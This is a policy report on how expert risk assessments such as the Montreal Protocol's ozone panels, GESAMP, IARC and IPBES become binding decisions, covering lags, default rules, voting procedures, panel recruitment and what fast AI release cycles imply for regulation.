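# How expert risk assessments lead to binding decisions, and what this implies for AI

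## Assessments, decisions and the four expert systems

Governments ask panels of experts to assess risks that a single ministry could hardly judge alone, such as damage to the ozone layer, chemical spills at sea, the causes of cancer and the loss of species. Some findings become law within months, while others that are equally sound and widely accepted have no legal effect. Governments have now begun to commission assessments of artificial intelligence (AI), and face the same question of what should follow from a finding.

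A recent case shows how wide the gap between an assessment and a binding decision can be. In February 2026 the member governments of IPBES, the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services, approved the summary of a report on business and biodiversity. Delegates negotiated the text for five days and then passed it without further comment, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–9 February 2026* (2026). One of the summary's key messages is that all businesses have a responsibility to address their effects on nature. In November a group of French companies, public authorities, financial firms and civil society organisations endorsed the summary in a joint declaration, published by the French biodiversity agency, OFB (2026). They promised to help put the findings into practice, each in their own role. Neither the approval nor the declaration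 obliges any company to do anything.

Between those two dates, governments met in Armenia to revive their commitment to halt and reverse the destruction of nature by 2030, because efforts so far had fallen short, according to CNA's *Nations commit to get nature goals back on track* (2026). The shortfall has many causes, and an eight-month-old report could hardly have prevented it. But more time would not have given governments a duty to act on the report, because the procedure has no step for making it binding.

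### Terms

An assessment is an expert review and judgement of existing knowledge, made to inform a decision. It differs from research, and the IPBES guide for authors rules out new primary studies, though authors may re-analyse data to answer a specific question. *Expert Advice and Global Environmental Governance* (2025), an interview study with 18 people who had worked for the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, reports that assessors often have to judge work in fields where they could not do original research. Assessments also cover far more literature than a research project does. The IPCC's latest round covered more than 66,000 articles. One interviewee thought the main benefit was to "take arguments about science off the table" when governments negotiate. That helps a good deal, but it doesn't change anyone's legal duties.

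A binding decision obliges states, companies or ships to do something or to stop doing it, unlike advice or a voluntary target. The coupling, or link, is the rule or practice by which an expert finding leads to such a decision. Some links contain a trigger, which is a finding or score that by law starts a duty, a review or a restriction.

Every link also has a default rule, which determines what applies until there is an assessment or decision. Suppose a company wants to ship a new chemical in bulk. If the default allows shipment until someone demonstrates harm, the company benefits from delay. If the default forbids shipment until experts have assessed the chemical, the company has a reason to hand over its data quickly. The default can therefore change the company's incentives even when the experts and their methods are the same.

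People often confuse hazard with risk. Hazard is the capacity to cause harm, while risk also depends on how likely and how large the harm is under actual exposure. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classifies hazards by the strength of the evidence, not by the size of the risk. It puts both tobacco smoking and processed meat in Group 1, "carcinogenic to humans", because the evidence that each can cause cancer is convincing. Yet long-term smoking carries a much higher risk of cancer than long-term consumption of processed meat, as IARC (2025) explains.

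A link triggered by hazard can operate as soon as experts agree on what an agent can do. A link triggered by risk has to wait for exposure data, but it can spare uses that harm hardly anyone. IARC (2019), in the Preamble that governs its evaluations, defends naming hazards even where the risk looks low, because exposure may be slight but widespread, and for many populations nobody has measured it. IARC also says that identifying a hazard "should trigger some action to protect public health", but it does not recommend any regulation or legislation, leaving others to create the link.

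### Timing a link

Four dates make it possible to compare cases as different as a refrigerant and a pesticide:

- **Finding published:** the experts' result becomes available to those who could act on it.
- **Decision adopted:** a body with legal authority settles on a rule.
- **Duty in force:** the rule starts to bind.
- **Compliance observed:** measurements, inspections or reports show whether those under the duty are meeting it.

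The lag is the time from the publication of a finding to the resulting duty's entry into force. Meetings, negotiation and votes take up the time before the decision, and ratification, notice periods and the practical work of changing equipment take up the time after it. The record should also include compliance, although it falls outside the lag, because a duty can enter into force without changing what people do.

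Preparation comes before the lag and can take longer. IPBES governments approved the outline of the business report in July 2022 and its summary in February 2026, three years and seven months later. IARC works faster. It announces the agents for review about a year ahead, and the experts then meet for about eight days. Its meeting on the pesticides atrazine, alachlor and vinclozolin ended on 4 November 2025, and on 21 November IARC was answering public questions about the published results (IARC, 2025). When the full volume comes later, as it does here, the lag is measured from the short summary, because regulators can already act on it.

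### The four systems

The three ozone panels inform the parties to one treaty, the governments that belong to the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Under the protocol, countries have phased out nearly all production of the main chemicals that thin the ozone layer. One panel covers the science of the atmosphere, another covers the effects of ozone loss on health and the environment, and the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) covers substitutes, feasibility and cost. Hundreds of scientists take part in the first panel, while TEAP has about 18 to 22 members and draws on five specialist committees. The treaty requires the parties to convene expert panels at least every four years, and they can ask for further reports in between. TEAP "does not recommend policy", according to the terms of reference in UNEP's *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer*. The governments make the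 decisions at their regular Meeting of the Parties.

GESAMP, the Joint Group of Experts on the Scientific Aspects of Marine Environmental Protection, has advised the United Nations since 1969. Ten UN organisations sponsor it. Its chair, Watson-Wright (2025), writes in *GESAMP and SCOR* that these organisations request and support its assessments, and that groups of specialists, each chaired by a GESAMP member, carry them out. At the time, GESAMP had 13 members plus independent experts. They act as individuals and don't represent governments or employers, which UN Atlas of the Oceans' *Joint Group of Experts on the Scientific Aspects of Marine Environmental Protection* links to the independence of their advice. GESAMP produces reports and, for chemicals that ships carry, hazard profiles, which are sets of scores for toxicity, persistence and other properties. GESAMP's own description, quoted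 by the shipping website Maritime Cyprus, compares a hazard profile to a fingerprint. On shipping matters, the governments on the committees of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, make the decisions.

IARC, the cancer agency of the World Health Organization (WHO), is an expert body too, but it convenes a new Working Group for each volume of its *Monographs*. The pesticide meeting brought together 22 experts from 12 countries. IARC selects experts for their knowledge of the subject and excludes people with conflicts of interest from the evaluation. Anyone may nominate an agent for review, and an outside advisory group recommends priorities about every five years. IARC's *Standard Operating Procedure (SOP)* (2026) gives its director the final choice of agents and dates. The Working Group classifies agents, using Group 1 for those that are carcinogenic to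 humans, Group 2A for probable carcinogens and Group 2B for possible ones. WHO headquarters, not IARC, analyses the risk in particular situations. No single body is responsible for deciding what happens next, and national regulators, legislatures and international agencies each use the result in their own way.

IPBES, by contrast, is an intergovernmental platform. It had 153 member states in February 2026, by which time the United States had announced that it would leave. Governments sit in its Plenary, which starts each assessment after an expert panel has ranked the requests IPBES receives by priority. Unpaid experts write the chapters. At the end, the Plenary merely accepts the chapters but approves the Summary for Policymakers line by line, according to the IPBES guide. The findings are meant to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. Binding decisions have to come from elsewhere,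 for instance from national parliaments or from the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a separate treaty.

Greater government involvement in the science therefore does not give an assessment greater legal effect. Governments negotiate the wording of an IPBES summary, but the summary does not oblige them to do anything. Experts on the ozone panels take no instructions from governments, yet their reports go to a meeting that can change the law.

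TEAP, IARC and IPBES all refrain from prescribing policy, so how boldly the experts speak doesn't explain the difference either. In *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025) argue that keeping assessment separate from regulation protects the experts' credibility and helps governments use the findings. Their leading example is the UN's committee on atomic radiation, which has evaluated radiation risks since 1955 without any power to regulate, and whose work informs other agencies' safety standards. The example supports the claim about credibility better than the claim about use because, as they acknowledge, the committee depends on other bodies to act. Whether those bodies act depends on how the committee's assessments are linked to their decisions.

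### Five kinds of link

A treaty can require its parties to review their rules at fixed intervals in light of an expert report, though they remain free to leave the rules unchanged. How well this works depends heavily on timing. For the first ozone review, the terms of reference that UNEP reproduces required the economic report ten months before the meeting at which governments would consider the findings and assess the controls.

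Governments can go further and adopt a rule that converts scores into duties. They argue once, in general terms, about which duties should follow from a given level of toxicity or persistence. Experts then score each substance, and the scores help determine what type of ship may carry it and whether the crew may discharge its residues at sea. A shipping company can contest the score but has little room to contest the duties that follow from it.

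Case-by-case approval suits products that differ too much for a general formula. Ships take on ballast water for stability and may release living organisms with it in another part of the world, so manufacturers sell systems that treat the water, some of them with chemicals known as active substances. A GESAMP group established in November 2005 reviews the proposals for such systems, and IMO grants or refuses approval. The arrangement depends mainly on its default rule, which keeps a system off the market until it is approved. If the experts are slow or short of staff, this rule delays useful products as well as harmful ones.

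Expert assessments sometimes have legal effect because a law refers to an expert body's list. For example, a legislature can require businesses to warn customers about any substance on the list, or to protect workers from it. A new entry may then have legal effect without a new vote, even in a country whose officials took no part in the evaluation. Lawmakers who pass such a law are trusting findings that nobody has yet made. The experts may also be answering a narrower question than the law assumes, for example about hazard when the law is concerned with risk.

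The link between assessment and decision is weakest when governments don't have to respond to the advice. They may adopt it, reject it or leave it unanswered, and the legal outcome is the same until they choose to act. Most of the work of IPBES is advice of this kind. It can still influence company strategies or declarations like the French one, but its effect depends on the goodwill of its readers.

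These kinds apply to particular findings rather than whole institutions. A single body, GESAMP, works with three of them. Besides scoring chemicals and reviewing ballast systems, it advises the parties to the London Protocol, a treaty on dumping at sea, on which marine geoengineering techniques they might consider listing, according to IMO's *GESAMP*. The sponsors and independence rules are much the same across all three, but the legal consequences are quite different.

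### Why the lag matters more when technology moves fast

Atrazine is the same molecule it was in 1998, when an earlier IARC Working Group evaluated it. A new Working Group had more evidence when it placed atrazine in Group 2A in 2025, but a rule that a government adopts now will still apply to the substance the experts examined. With a chemical, the problem with a long lag is the harm that occurs before the rule is adopted.

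An AI system, by contrast, may be superseded before a decision about it takes effect. Suppose that a developer releases a new model every six months, that a government needs nine months to turn a finding into a decision, and that the decision takes another nine months to enter into force. By then the developer has released three successors. Even if the finding was correct and the decision well drafted, the decision may require safeguards against a weakness that the developer has already removed, or fail to cover an ability that the assessed model did not have.

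Velasco and colleagues conclude that AI needs faster reporting than traditional panels provide, and the UN has asked its new scientific panel on AI for a report every year. Existing institutions would struggle to match that pace. An IPBES assessment of spatial planning, on what the platform calls a fast track, got the go-ahead in 2023 and is due in 2027. Faster reporting would not shorten the months or years between a published finding and a duty in force. If an annual report feeds into a three-year decision procedure, two newer reports will have come out before anyone has to comply. Line-by-line approval by governments also slows reports, but Velasco and colleagues think it secures the governments' political support, which a later binding decision may need.

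## Writing a duty to review into the treaty: the Montreal Protocol's controls

The governments that signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 expected ozone science to advance, so they included a timetable for reviewing the treaty's controls (Article 6). They also included a way to tighten those controls without each country having to ratify every change (Article 2(9)). Within three years, they had used these provisions to replace a plan to halve one family of chemicals with a plan to eliminate it.

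The chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which cooled refrigerators, propelled the contents of spray cans, cleaned electronics and put the bubbles in insulating foam. High in the atmosphere, sunlight breaks CFCs apart, and the chlorine they release destroys ozone. Halons, the gases in many fire extinguishers, release bromine, which also destroys ozone.

### The duty to review

The timetable works backwards from the date of the review. In the current text, which UNEP's *Article 6* reproduces, there are three steps:

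1. At least a year before each review, the parties convene panels of experts in science, environment, technology and economics, and decide who sits on them and what they should examine.
2. Within a year of that, the panels send their conclusions to the parties through the treaty's secretariat.
3. The parties assess the control measures in the light of the available information, in 1990 and at least every four years thereafter.

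The parties must assess the controls but are free to leave them unchanged, because Article 6 uses "shall" for the assessment and Article 2(9) uses "may" for any decision that follows.

A working group in The Hague set up four panels in October 1988, before the treaty entered into force on 1 January 1989. The parties approved the arrangement at their first meeting, in Helsinki in May 1989. The technology and economics panels merged after 1990 to form TEAP.

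The 1987 text, in the version on EUR-Lex, also tied the first reviews to a default rule. Parties had to cut CFC production and consumption to half their 1986 levels "unless the Parties decide otherwise" in light of the Article 6 assessments. Cancelling the cut required two-thirds of the parties voting, representing at least two-thirds of total consumption. If a review ended in deadlock, the cut therefore went ahead, and countries with just over a third of consumption could block its cancellation. A deadlock over cuts deeper than 50%, however, left the 50% limit in place.

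### How an adjustment binds everyone

An adjustment changes the controls on a substance that the treaty already covers. UNEP's *Article 2* requires the secretariat to send the proposal to all parties at least six months before the meeting. At the meeting, the parties must make every effort to reach consensus. If they fail, they can vote "as a last resort". The adjustment then passes if two-thirds of the parties present and voting support it, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the rest. The decision binds all parties and takes effect six months after the UN, as the treaty's depositary, formally notifies them, unless they choose another date.

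Originally, the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled substances. Canada, the United States, Europe and Japan accounted for about 80% of world consumption, so this rule gave them a collective veto and gave developing countries no comparable protection. In 1989, several developing countries asked that no decision affecting them pass without the consent of every developing country present and voting. Governments replaced the consumption rule in the London Amendment (UNEP, *Annex II*, 1990), which required the consent of only a majority of developing countries.

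A government that votes against an adjustment must still comply with it, because it accepted the procedure when it joined the treaty. The adjustment needs no ratification, and Article 2(9) gives no right to opt out. Governments were probably more willing to give up this much control because the procedure covers only substances that the parties have already agreed to control. A government can be outvoted on how far and how fast to cut those substances, but not on whether to regulate a new chemical.

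### What the panels reported in 1989

The first panels worked quickly. UNEP's *Draft Synthesis Report* (1989), dated 25 July, summarized their findings for delegates. Governments went through the draft, and UNEP's *Synthesis Report* (1989) followed in November.

In 1987 negotiators relied on a prediction that ozone would thin if CFC use kept growing. Two years later the science panel, which drew on 136 scientists from 25 countries, reported losses that had already happened. It attributed the Antarctic ozone hole mainly to man-made chlorine and bromine. It also found a decline of several per cent in winter ozone over the middle and high northern latitudes between 1969 and 1988, which known natural processes could not explain. The models behind the 1987 treaty had left out the reactions on polar clouds that cause the hole, so future losses could well exceed the forecasts.

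The panel could also name a target, because the ozone hole had appeared when chlorine in the atmosphere reached 1.5 to 2 parts per billion. By 1989 the level was about 3. The draft synthesis compared the chlorine levels that models predicted for 2050 under five sets of controls. The treaty did not cover two of the chemicals in the comparison, methyl chloroform (a common solvent) and carbon tetrachloride (mostly a raw material for making CFCs). The models also included HCFCs, substitutes that contain chlorine but break down sooner than CFCs.

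| Controls | Chlorine in 2050, parts per billion |
|---|---|
| 1987 treaty unchanged | about 8 |
| CFC phase-out only | about 6 |
| CFC phase-out, freeze on methyl chloroform | about 4.5 |
| Phase-out of CFCs, methyl chloroform and carbon tetrachloride | about 3.5 |
| The same, with fewer and milder HCFCs | slightly below the 1989 level |

All five scenarios optimistically assumed that every country would take part. Even so, eliminating only CFCs would have left twice as much chlorine in the air as in 1989. Delegates who had come to argue about when to eliminate CFCs now also had to argue about which other substances to control.

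The technology panel, with 110 experts from 22 countries, assessed how far industry could cut its use of CFCs. The July draft estimated a feasible cut of 95–98% in the five controlled CFCs by 2000, which the November text changed to "at least 95 per cent". The panel reached the figure by assessing each use separately. It estimated that foam makers, who used a quarter of the world's CFCs, could cut their use by 60–70% by 1993, and that electronics firms could stop cleaning with CFC-113 by 2000. Refrigeration would take longest, since cars with CFC air conditioning would still be on the road after 2000. The panel assumed that substitutes then in toxicity testing would prove safe and reach the market.

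Without this second report, a delegate who disliked the science panel's conclusion could have argued that a phase-out was impossible. The economics panel added that the first 50% of the phase-out would cost little or nothing overall, but that completing it in much less than ten years would raise costs substantially because firms would have to scrap equipment early. It judged the benefits of protecting ozone to be far greater than the costs, though it could not estimate those benefits in money.

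UNEP's *Final Report* (1989) records that some delegations disputed the economics at a working group in Nairobi from 28 August to 5 September. They complained that only two experts from developing countries had served on that panel, and argued that substitutes were technically feasible but could not compete on price unless governments restricted CFCs. They also said the extra cost would fall most heavily on poorer countries, which had done little to cause the problem. The synthesis itself put the price of the new chemicals at two to five times that of CFCs.

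Delegates could edit the synthesis, but the chairman ruled that any change had to be based on the panels' reports. Some edits were significant. The July draft presented five sets of controls as "options", but the November version put them in an appendix as "example scenarios", with a note that they did not come directly from the panels' reports. The July draft had also suggested that conservation could reduce halon consumption by 50–60% by 1997, while the later version recorded that the experts disagreed on a timetable.

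### From half to zero

Mostafa Tolba, who headed the UN Environment Programme, opened the Nairobi meeting with a proposal to end CFC production by 2000, cut consumption by 95% by the same date and end it by 2005. Several delegations wanted to go faster, and some saw no reason for separate dates. The parties agreed on a schedule in London on 29 June 1990. The text in the US Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) requires cuts from 1986 levels of 50% by 1995, 85% by 1997 and 100% by 2000, but allows some extra production to supply developing countries. Governments went somewhat beyond what the technology panel had been sure was feasible. They also agreed to review the schedule in 1992 "with the objective of accelerating" it, two years before Article 6 required another review.

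The panels reported again in late 1991. According to UNEP's *Synthesis of the Reports of the Ozone Scientific Assessment Panel* (1991), world CFC consumption was already 40% below its 1986 level, and developed countries were on course to reach the 50% cut three years early. But the findings on ozone had worsened. Ozone was now thinning in spring and summer too, when people spend more time in the sun, and even with full compliance chlorine would peak at about 4.1 parts per billion around 2000. The parties had asked TEAP in June 1991 to study an earlier phase-out, "for example by 1997", and it identified substitutes that would allow CFCs to be almost eliminated between 1995 and 1997. In Copenhagen in November 1992, governments brought the phase-out date for developed countries forward to 1 January 1996.

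The lag for each step appears below, split into the time from finding to decision and the time from decision to entry into force.

| Decision on CFCs | Finding | Adopted | In force | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal: 50% cut | mid-1970s | 16 September 1987 | 1 January 1989 | about 12 years, then 15 months |
| London: zero by 2000 | 25 July 1989 | 29 June 1990 | 7 March 1991 | 11 + 8 = 19 months |
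| Copenhagen: zero by 1996 | November 1991 | 25 November 1992 | 22 September 1993 | 12 + 10 = 22 months |
| Vienna: dates for developing countries | 30 November 1994 | 7 December 1995 | 5 August 1996 | 12 + 8 = 20 months |

The first row starts with the hypothesis that CFCs could destroy ozone, before any treaty existed. The last row starts with the deadline for the panels' 1994 reports, and its later dates come from the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). Once Articles 6 and 2(9) were in place, the lag stayed close to 20 months through three rounds. The procedure doesn't explain all of the improvement over 1987, because the evidence was also stronger by then and substitutes were becoming available.

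Preparing and negotiating the decision took up nearly a year of each lag. The six months' notice and some paperwork followed. Judging by the date the London controls entered into force, the UN sent the notice about ten weeks after the meeting; after Copenhagen it took nearly four months. The 1989 panels estimated that each further year of CFC emissions at the then-current rate would add about five years to the wait for chlorine to fall below 2 parts per billion. At that ratio, the 19 months before the London controls took effect could have added about eight years to the wait if CFC use had not already been falling.

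The London adjustment set the final date for ending CFCs nearly nine years after it entered into force, and the Copenhagen adjustment set it just over two years after. The London Amendment let developing countries follow ten years behind, so the Vienna meeting fixed their final date at 2010. The adjustments bound developing countries too, but on this later schedule.

UNEP's *Synthesis of the Reports of the Scientific, Environmental Effects* (1999) compares the projected atmospheric effects of each decision. The London controls sharply slowed the projected growth of chlorine and bromine, but would have allowed rapid growth to resume later. The projections first included a peak under the Copenhagen controls and first ruled out renewed growth under the Vienna controls, assuming that every country complied. By the time of that review, measurements showed that the combined total of chlorine and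 bromine in the lower atmosphere had peaked in about 1994.

### Why new substances need an amendment

Governments could not use an adjustment to control methyl chloroform or carbon tetrachloride, because neither was on the treaty's list. Article 2(10) lets parties add a substance on the basis of the same assessments, but only by amending the treaty, and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it.

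| Amendment | Main addition | Adopted | In force | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | other CFCs, carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform | 29 June 1990 | 10 August 1992 | 25 |
| Copenhagen | HCFCs, methyl bromide | 25 November 1992 | 14 June 1994 | 19 |
| Montreal | trade licences | 17 September 1997 | 10 November 1999 | 26 |
| Beijing | bromochloromethane | 3 December 1999 | 25 February 2002 | 27 |
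| Kigali | HFCs | 15 October 2016 | 1 January 2019 | 27 |

At the London meeting, the same governments used the same evidence to adopt both kinds of measure in the same week, so the two can be compared fairly. The adjustment for the original CFCs took effect after eight months and bound every party. The amendment took another 17 months and then bound only the parties that had ratified it. The wait did little harm in those countries, because the first limits on the new substances were not due until 1993, but the other parties had no limits on those substances.

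States that stayed out did face pressure through trade. Under the London Amendment, parties had to ban imports of each newly listed substance from any state that had not accepted the controls on it, even if that state belonged to the original protocol. A producing state that declined to ratify could therefore lose customers abroad.

An amendment can also move quickly when governments want it to. The panels identified methyl bromide, a pesticide, as a significant threat to ozone in their 1991 assessment, and governments added it to the treaty in Copenhagen a year later. It took about 31 months to go from the finding to entry into force, nine more than for the CFC adjustment agreed at the same meeting. The parties need this slower route only once for each substance, because they can tighten controls by adjustment after a chemical is on the list.

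### Reporting between full assessments

A four-year cycle could leave governments unaware of a problem that surfaced in the second year. In Copenhagen the parties therefore also adopted *Decision IV/13* (UNEP), which sets out what the panels should do between assessments. TEAP must report every year on progress in replacing the controlled substances, and assess the alternatives, including their direct and indirect effects on global warming. The decision also encourages the panels to meet once a year so that their co-chairs can tell the parties about "any significant developments which, in their opinion, deserve such notice".

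The words "in their opinion" let the experts raise a development without waiting for any government to ask about it or agree that it is significant. UNEP still lists decision IV/13 as a basis for TEAP's 2026 progress report. The panels' next full assessments are due on 31 December 2026, with a synthesis to follow by 30 April 2027.

Decision IV/13 gets news to governments sooner but doesn't change the rest of the procedure. Nobody has to respond to a warning. A party that proposes an adjustment in response must still give six months' notice before the meeting, and the adjustment normally takes effect six months after the UN's notification. Even if the parties agree immediately, these two periods add up to at least a year.

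### Consensus and the missing substances

The voting rule has never really been tested. In July 2026 the treaty's executive secretary, Megumi Seki, warned delegates in Bangkok that they might have to vote on a disputed seat on the committee that handles non-compliance. According to UNEP's *Report of the forty-eighth meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026), she said a vote would mark the first time in the protocol's 40 years that the parties had failed to find consensus. They avoided the vote the next day. But Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 14 July 2026* (2026) reports that the ten-member committee had been unable to meet since the dispute began in November 2025.

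There are two possible explanations for four decades without a vote. The possibility of losing may persuade reluctant governments to settle, so the voting rule works without being used. Or governments may propose only what nobody will block, so the rule matters little and the weakest acceptable proposal is adopted. The London and Copenhagen decisions were fairly ambitious, which favours the first explanation for CFCs. But in the committee dispute, delegates put up with eight months of paralysis rather than vote, even over a seat.

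A bigger difficulty is that Article 6 obliges the parties to assess existing controls, but not to decide on a chemical that has none. The protocol still does not control nitrous oxide, which comes largely from farming, although governments named it in an annex to the protocol's parent treaty, the Vienna Convention, in 1985. At the Bangkok meeting, one delegate pointed out that nitrous oxide emissions now equal those of all the controlled ozone-depleting substances combined, and he proposed asking the panels for more information.

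The longest delay concerned hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and do not deplete the ozone layer, but do warm the climate. The 1989 draft synthesis already listed their warming effects. HFC-134a, which soon became the standard coolant in new refrigerators and cars, had about a quarter of the warming effect of CFC-11, and HFC-143a had about three-quarters. The draft recommended that countries report data on HFCs, and Tolba proposed making this an annual duty. In London, governments introduced reporting for HCFCs but not for HFCs.

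The Kigali Amendment was agreed more than 27 years after that draft and entered into force more than 29 years after it. Some of that delay had causes other than a failure to heed a warning. In 1989 HFCs looked like a large improvement on the chemicals they would replace, and the panels considered them and HCFCs essential for getting rid of CFCs early. HFCs also didn't fit easily into an ozone treaty. Negotiators eventually justified including them through the Vienna Convention's wider obligation to protect health and the environment, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). Formal negotiations began seven years before the agreement, and even from that point the amendment took more than nine years to enter into force, compared with about 20 months for an adjustment. By 2016 HFC consumption was growing by 10–15% a year.

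Most of the time went on reaching agreement, and afterwards on schedules that start in 2019 for developed countries, 2024 for most developing countries and 2028 for a second group of developing countries. Slow ratification did not cause the delay, since the Kigali Amendment had the 20 ratifications it needed more than a year before it entered into force on 1 January 2019. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell the following year. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that 176 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment by mid-November 2026. Ten years after the Kigali meeting, the other 22, including Algeria, Libya and Sudan, still have no duty under the amendment to cut HFCs.

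## Choosing experts and questions: the Montreal Protocol's technology panel

Before governments agreed in 1990 and 1992 to end CFC production, a panel of experts had told them, use by use, how industry could manage without CFCs. Several groups had tried to produce such an assessment in the 1970s and failed. The panel owed much of its success to the people it recruited and to its narrow questions.

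### The 1979 studies

Edward Parson's *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2002) describes two 1979 estimates of how far the United States could cut its use of CFCs. The Rand Corporation, a research institute, put the largest achievable cut at 25%, whatever the price. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences put it at 50%. The researchers surveyed and interviewed companies, and a few industry experts took part in the Academy's study. Expert opinion varied widely, yet both studies supported the industry's position that cuts would be difficult, costly and dangerous.

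Officials who suspected that industry could do more had no way to prove it. To challenge a refrigerator maker's claim that it has no substitute, someone needs to know how a new coolant will behave with the compressor, the seals and the lubricating oil. Most people with that knowledge work for refrigerator makers or their suppliers. Parson points out that these experts' time is among a company's most valuable assets. A company has little reason to lend it to officials drafting restrictions on its business. When firms do take part, often because staying away would be politically risky, they tend to give advice too vague to use, or to argue that any change would be costly or harmful.

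Industry's influence was probably not the only reason the estimates were so low. UNEP's *Report of the Panel for Economic Assessment* (1989) warned that new options were appearing so fast that an analysis based only on current knowledge might overestimate the costs of replacing CFCs and underestimate the possible cuts. The same problem may well have affected the 1979 figures, since few firms had much reason to look for substitutes before any treaty threatened their supply of CFCs. The technology panel's much higher estimate in 1989 had the benefit of another decade of research, so better recruitment can explain only part of the difference.

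### Groups organised by use

The panel's organisers started work in late 1988, in some haste, because governments were already under pressure to tighten the treaty. The rush gave them unusual freedom to choose participants and write their reports with little political oversight. They soon decided that private companies held most of the expertise they needed, and designed the panel so that company engineers could easily take part.

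The panel had separate groups for refrigerants, solvents, foams and aerosols. Within each group, teams examined the technologies and working practices for particular applications. Most members came from companies that used the chemicals, and the rest from industry associations, governments, universities and campaign groups. They dealt with questions such as whether an electronics firm could clean circuit boards without CFC-113, and by when. An engineer can answer that from experience, and an engineer from a rival firm can check the answer. Engineers have no special authority on how much ozone loss the world should accept, and the panel left that question to governments.

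At first the organisers excluded companies that produced CFCs. The decision was contentious and reflected negotiators' distrust of firms that had obstructed controls for years. A phase-out would also take away the producers' product, whereas a company that used CFCs to clean circuit boards might not much care what it used instead. The exclusion ended in 1990, after the first assessment.

Unlike the technology panel, the economics panel had no rule excluding the chemical industry. Its members included an employee of the German chemical company Hoechst and a representative of the German chemical industry's association, and the British company ICI and the Italian company Montefluos sent observers. But the economics panel took its information on available substitutes from the technology panel's reports, so the producers' absence from the technology panel affected both panels.

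Governments and TEAP now share control over who joins. Governments nominate candidates, and the Meeting of the Parties appoints TEAP's senior members, including the co-chairs of its specialist committees. The co-chairs then appoint ordinary committee members in consultation with TEAP, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion by and information for the attention of the Thirty-Eighth* (2026). TEAP publishes a list of the expertise it lacks, and the parties have urged one another to consult its co-chairs before nominating anyone. This makes it harder for a government to fill the working groups with its own choices, but it doesn't guarantee a balanced group because TEAP still relies on governments' nominations. In July 2026 one of its co-chairs acknowledged that it was struggling to balance members' age, gender and region.

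A narrow question can lead to a decision within months. Canada asked TEAP to evaluate the steam plasma arc, which destroys waste refrigerants with superheated steam. A committee reviewed test results for four chemicals and found that the process destroyed well over 99.9% of each and released very little dioxin or acid gas. TEAP recommended approval in its May 2026 report, and governments approved the technology in November. Between the report and the approval, a delegate asked whether TEAP could also recommend the technology for other groups of chemicals. According to UNEP, the committee's co-chair replied that the application mentioned tests on 90 compounds without naming them, and that TEAP would need more information.

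### Why companies sent their best people

Companies joined TEAP's groups mainly because they needed help replacing CFCs. The 1987 treaty had just required a 50% cut, and firms in the United States and several other countries had already stopped using CFCs in spray cans, the one large use that was easy to replace. The remaining users had to find substitutes for harder applications while governments discussed deeper cuts. In TEAP's groups, they could work with specialists from other firms under an arrangement that protected them from antitrust law, which normally restricts cooperation between competitors. Even the largest companies could not have assembled as much expertise on their own.

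Members also learned which uses would be hardest to convert and where they might sell new products. Individual engineers gained prestige from collaborating with the best people in their field, many of whom worked for competitors. Some became enthusiasts who returned to their industries and urged others to switch.

While working out how far users could cut ozone-depleting chemicals, TEAP's groups also refined the methods that made deeper cuts possible. Companies' own reductions stayed ahead of the legal requirements, an effect Parson thinks was strong enough to make the regulations look almost superfluous. But the regulations had brought companies into the groups, and the expectation of future controls kept them there, so we can't tell from the voluntary cuts what industry would have done without the treaty.

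Parson attributes the panel's success to three conditions:

1. The problems were too hard for one organisation to solve easily, but focused enough for a joint technical group to make real progress.
2. Members knew enough about one another's work to spot partisan claims, and their commercial interests differed enough that they wanted to.
3. Members had private reasons to take part that were strong, but not so strong that they spent their time manoeuvring for individual advantage.

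Companies share their expertise because they expect a rule, but governments want that expertise before they adopt one, so the process is hard to start from nothing. In 1987 governments solved this by adopting a 50% cut that the technology panel had not yet assessed. They could correct the number later, and the cut gave companies a reason to help.

Parson compared the ozone panel with the IPCC's work on reducing greenhouse gas emissions. The IPCC recruited mainly academics, organised them around broad issues and put their chapters through long rounds of review. He judged the results too general to guide policy or help a company cut emissions. He proposed separate groups for narrower problems, such as the efficiency of steelmaking or household appliances, and thought a modest carbon price or a credible threat of regulation would be enough to attract firms. However, he had no example of the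 ozone model succeeding elsewhere to support his proposal.

### Opposed interests as a check on capture

Capture occurs when the companies taking part in an assessment steer it in their own favour. They may defend existing products, as CFC producers had done, or promote a particular replacement. TEAP had ground rules against bias and relied on its members' integrity and professional standards. Parson argues that these helped but were not enough, and that the mix of people in each group gave TEAP stronger protection.

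Suppose a company wants a group to declare its new solvent ready for use. Another member sells a competing solvent and knows this one's weaknesses. A third represents an electronics firm that would have to buy the solvent and would lose money if it damaged circuit boards. Both have the knowledge and motive to question the claim. The same mix of members also helps with the timetable, because firms selling alternatives gain from a quick phase-out, while firms buying them bear the cost if it comes too soon.

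The record up to 2002 suggests that this worked fairly well. TEAP often reported that users could make larger and faster cuts than people had believed, and its forecasts usually proved accurate or slightly cautious. Governments and others rarely disputed its conclusions, and those who did called them too cautious about as often as too ambitious. This record would be unlikely if industry had captured the panel to delay controls.

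Opposed interests offer less protection when no member has a reason to object. Some ozone-depleting chemicals serve as feedstock, the raw material for making other chemicals, and a small part escapes during this use. In the early 1990s TEAP estimated the loss at 0.5%, mostly from data on plants in the United States and the European Union. Its 2022 assessment put the most likely average at 3.6%. Nothing suggests that anyone kept the first figure low on purpose, and it may have been right for those plants. But neither the makers of these chemicals nor their customers stood to gain from finding a higher figure.

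The check failed outright in two situations that Parson describes. When companies believed they could block further controls, they didn't bother to send serious people, and the reports were technically weak and easier to attack. When they thought a judgement could make or ruin particular firms, they withheld information from one another. Adding more industry experts would have solved neither problem. Governments needed to make the threat of regulation credible in the first case and, in the second, to ask a question whose answer wouldn't decide which company won.

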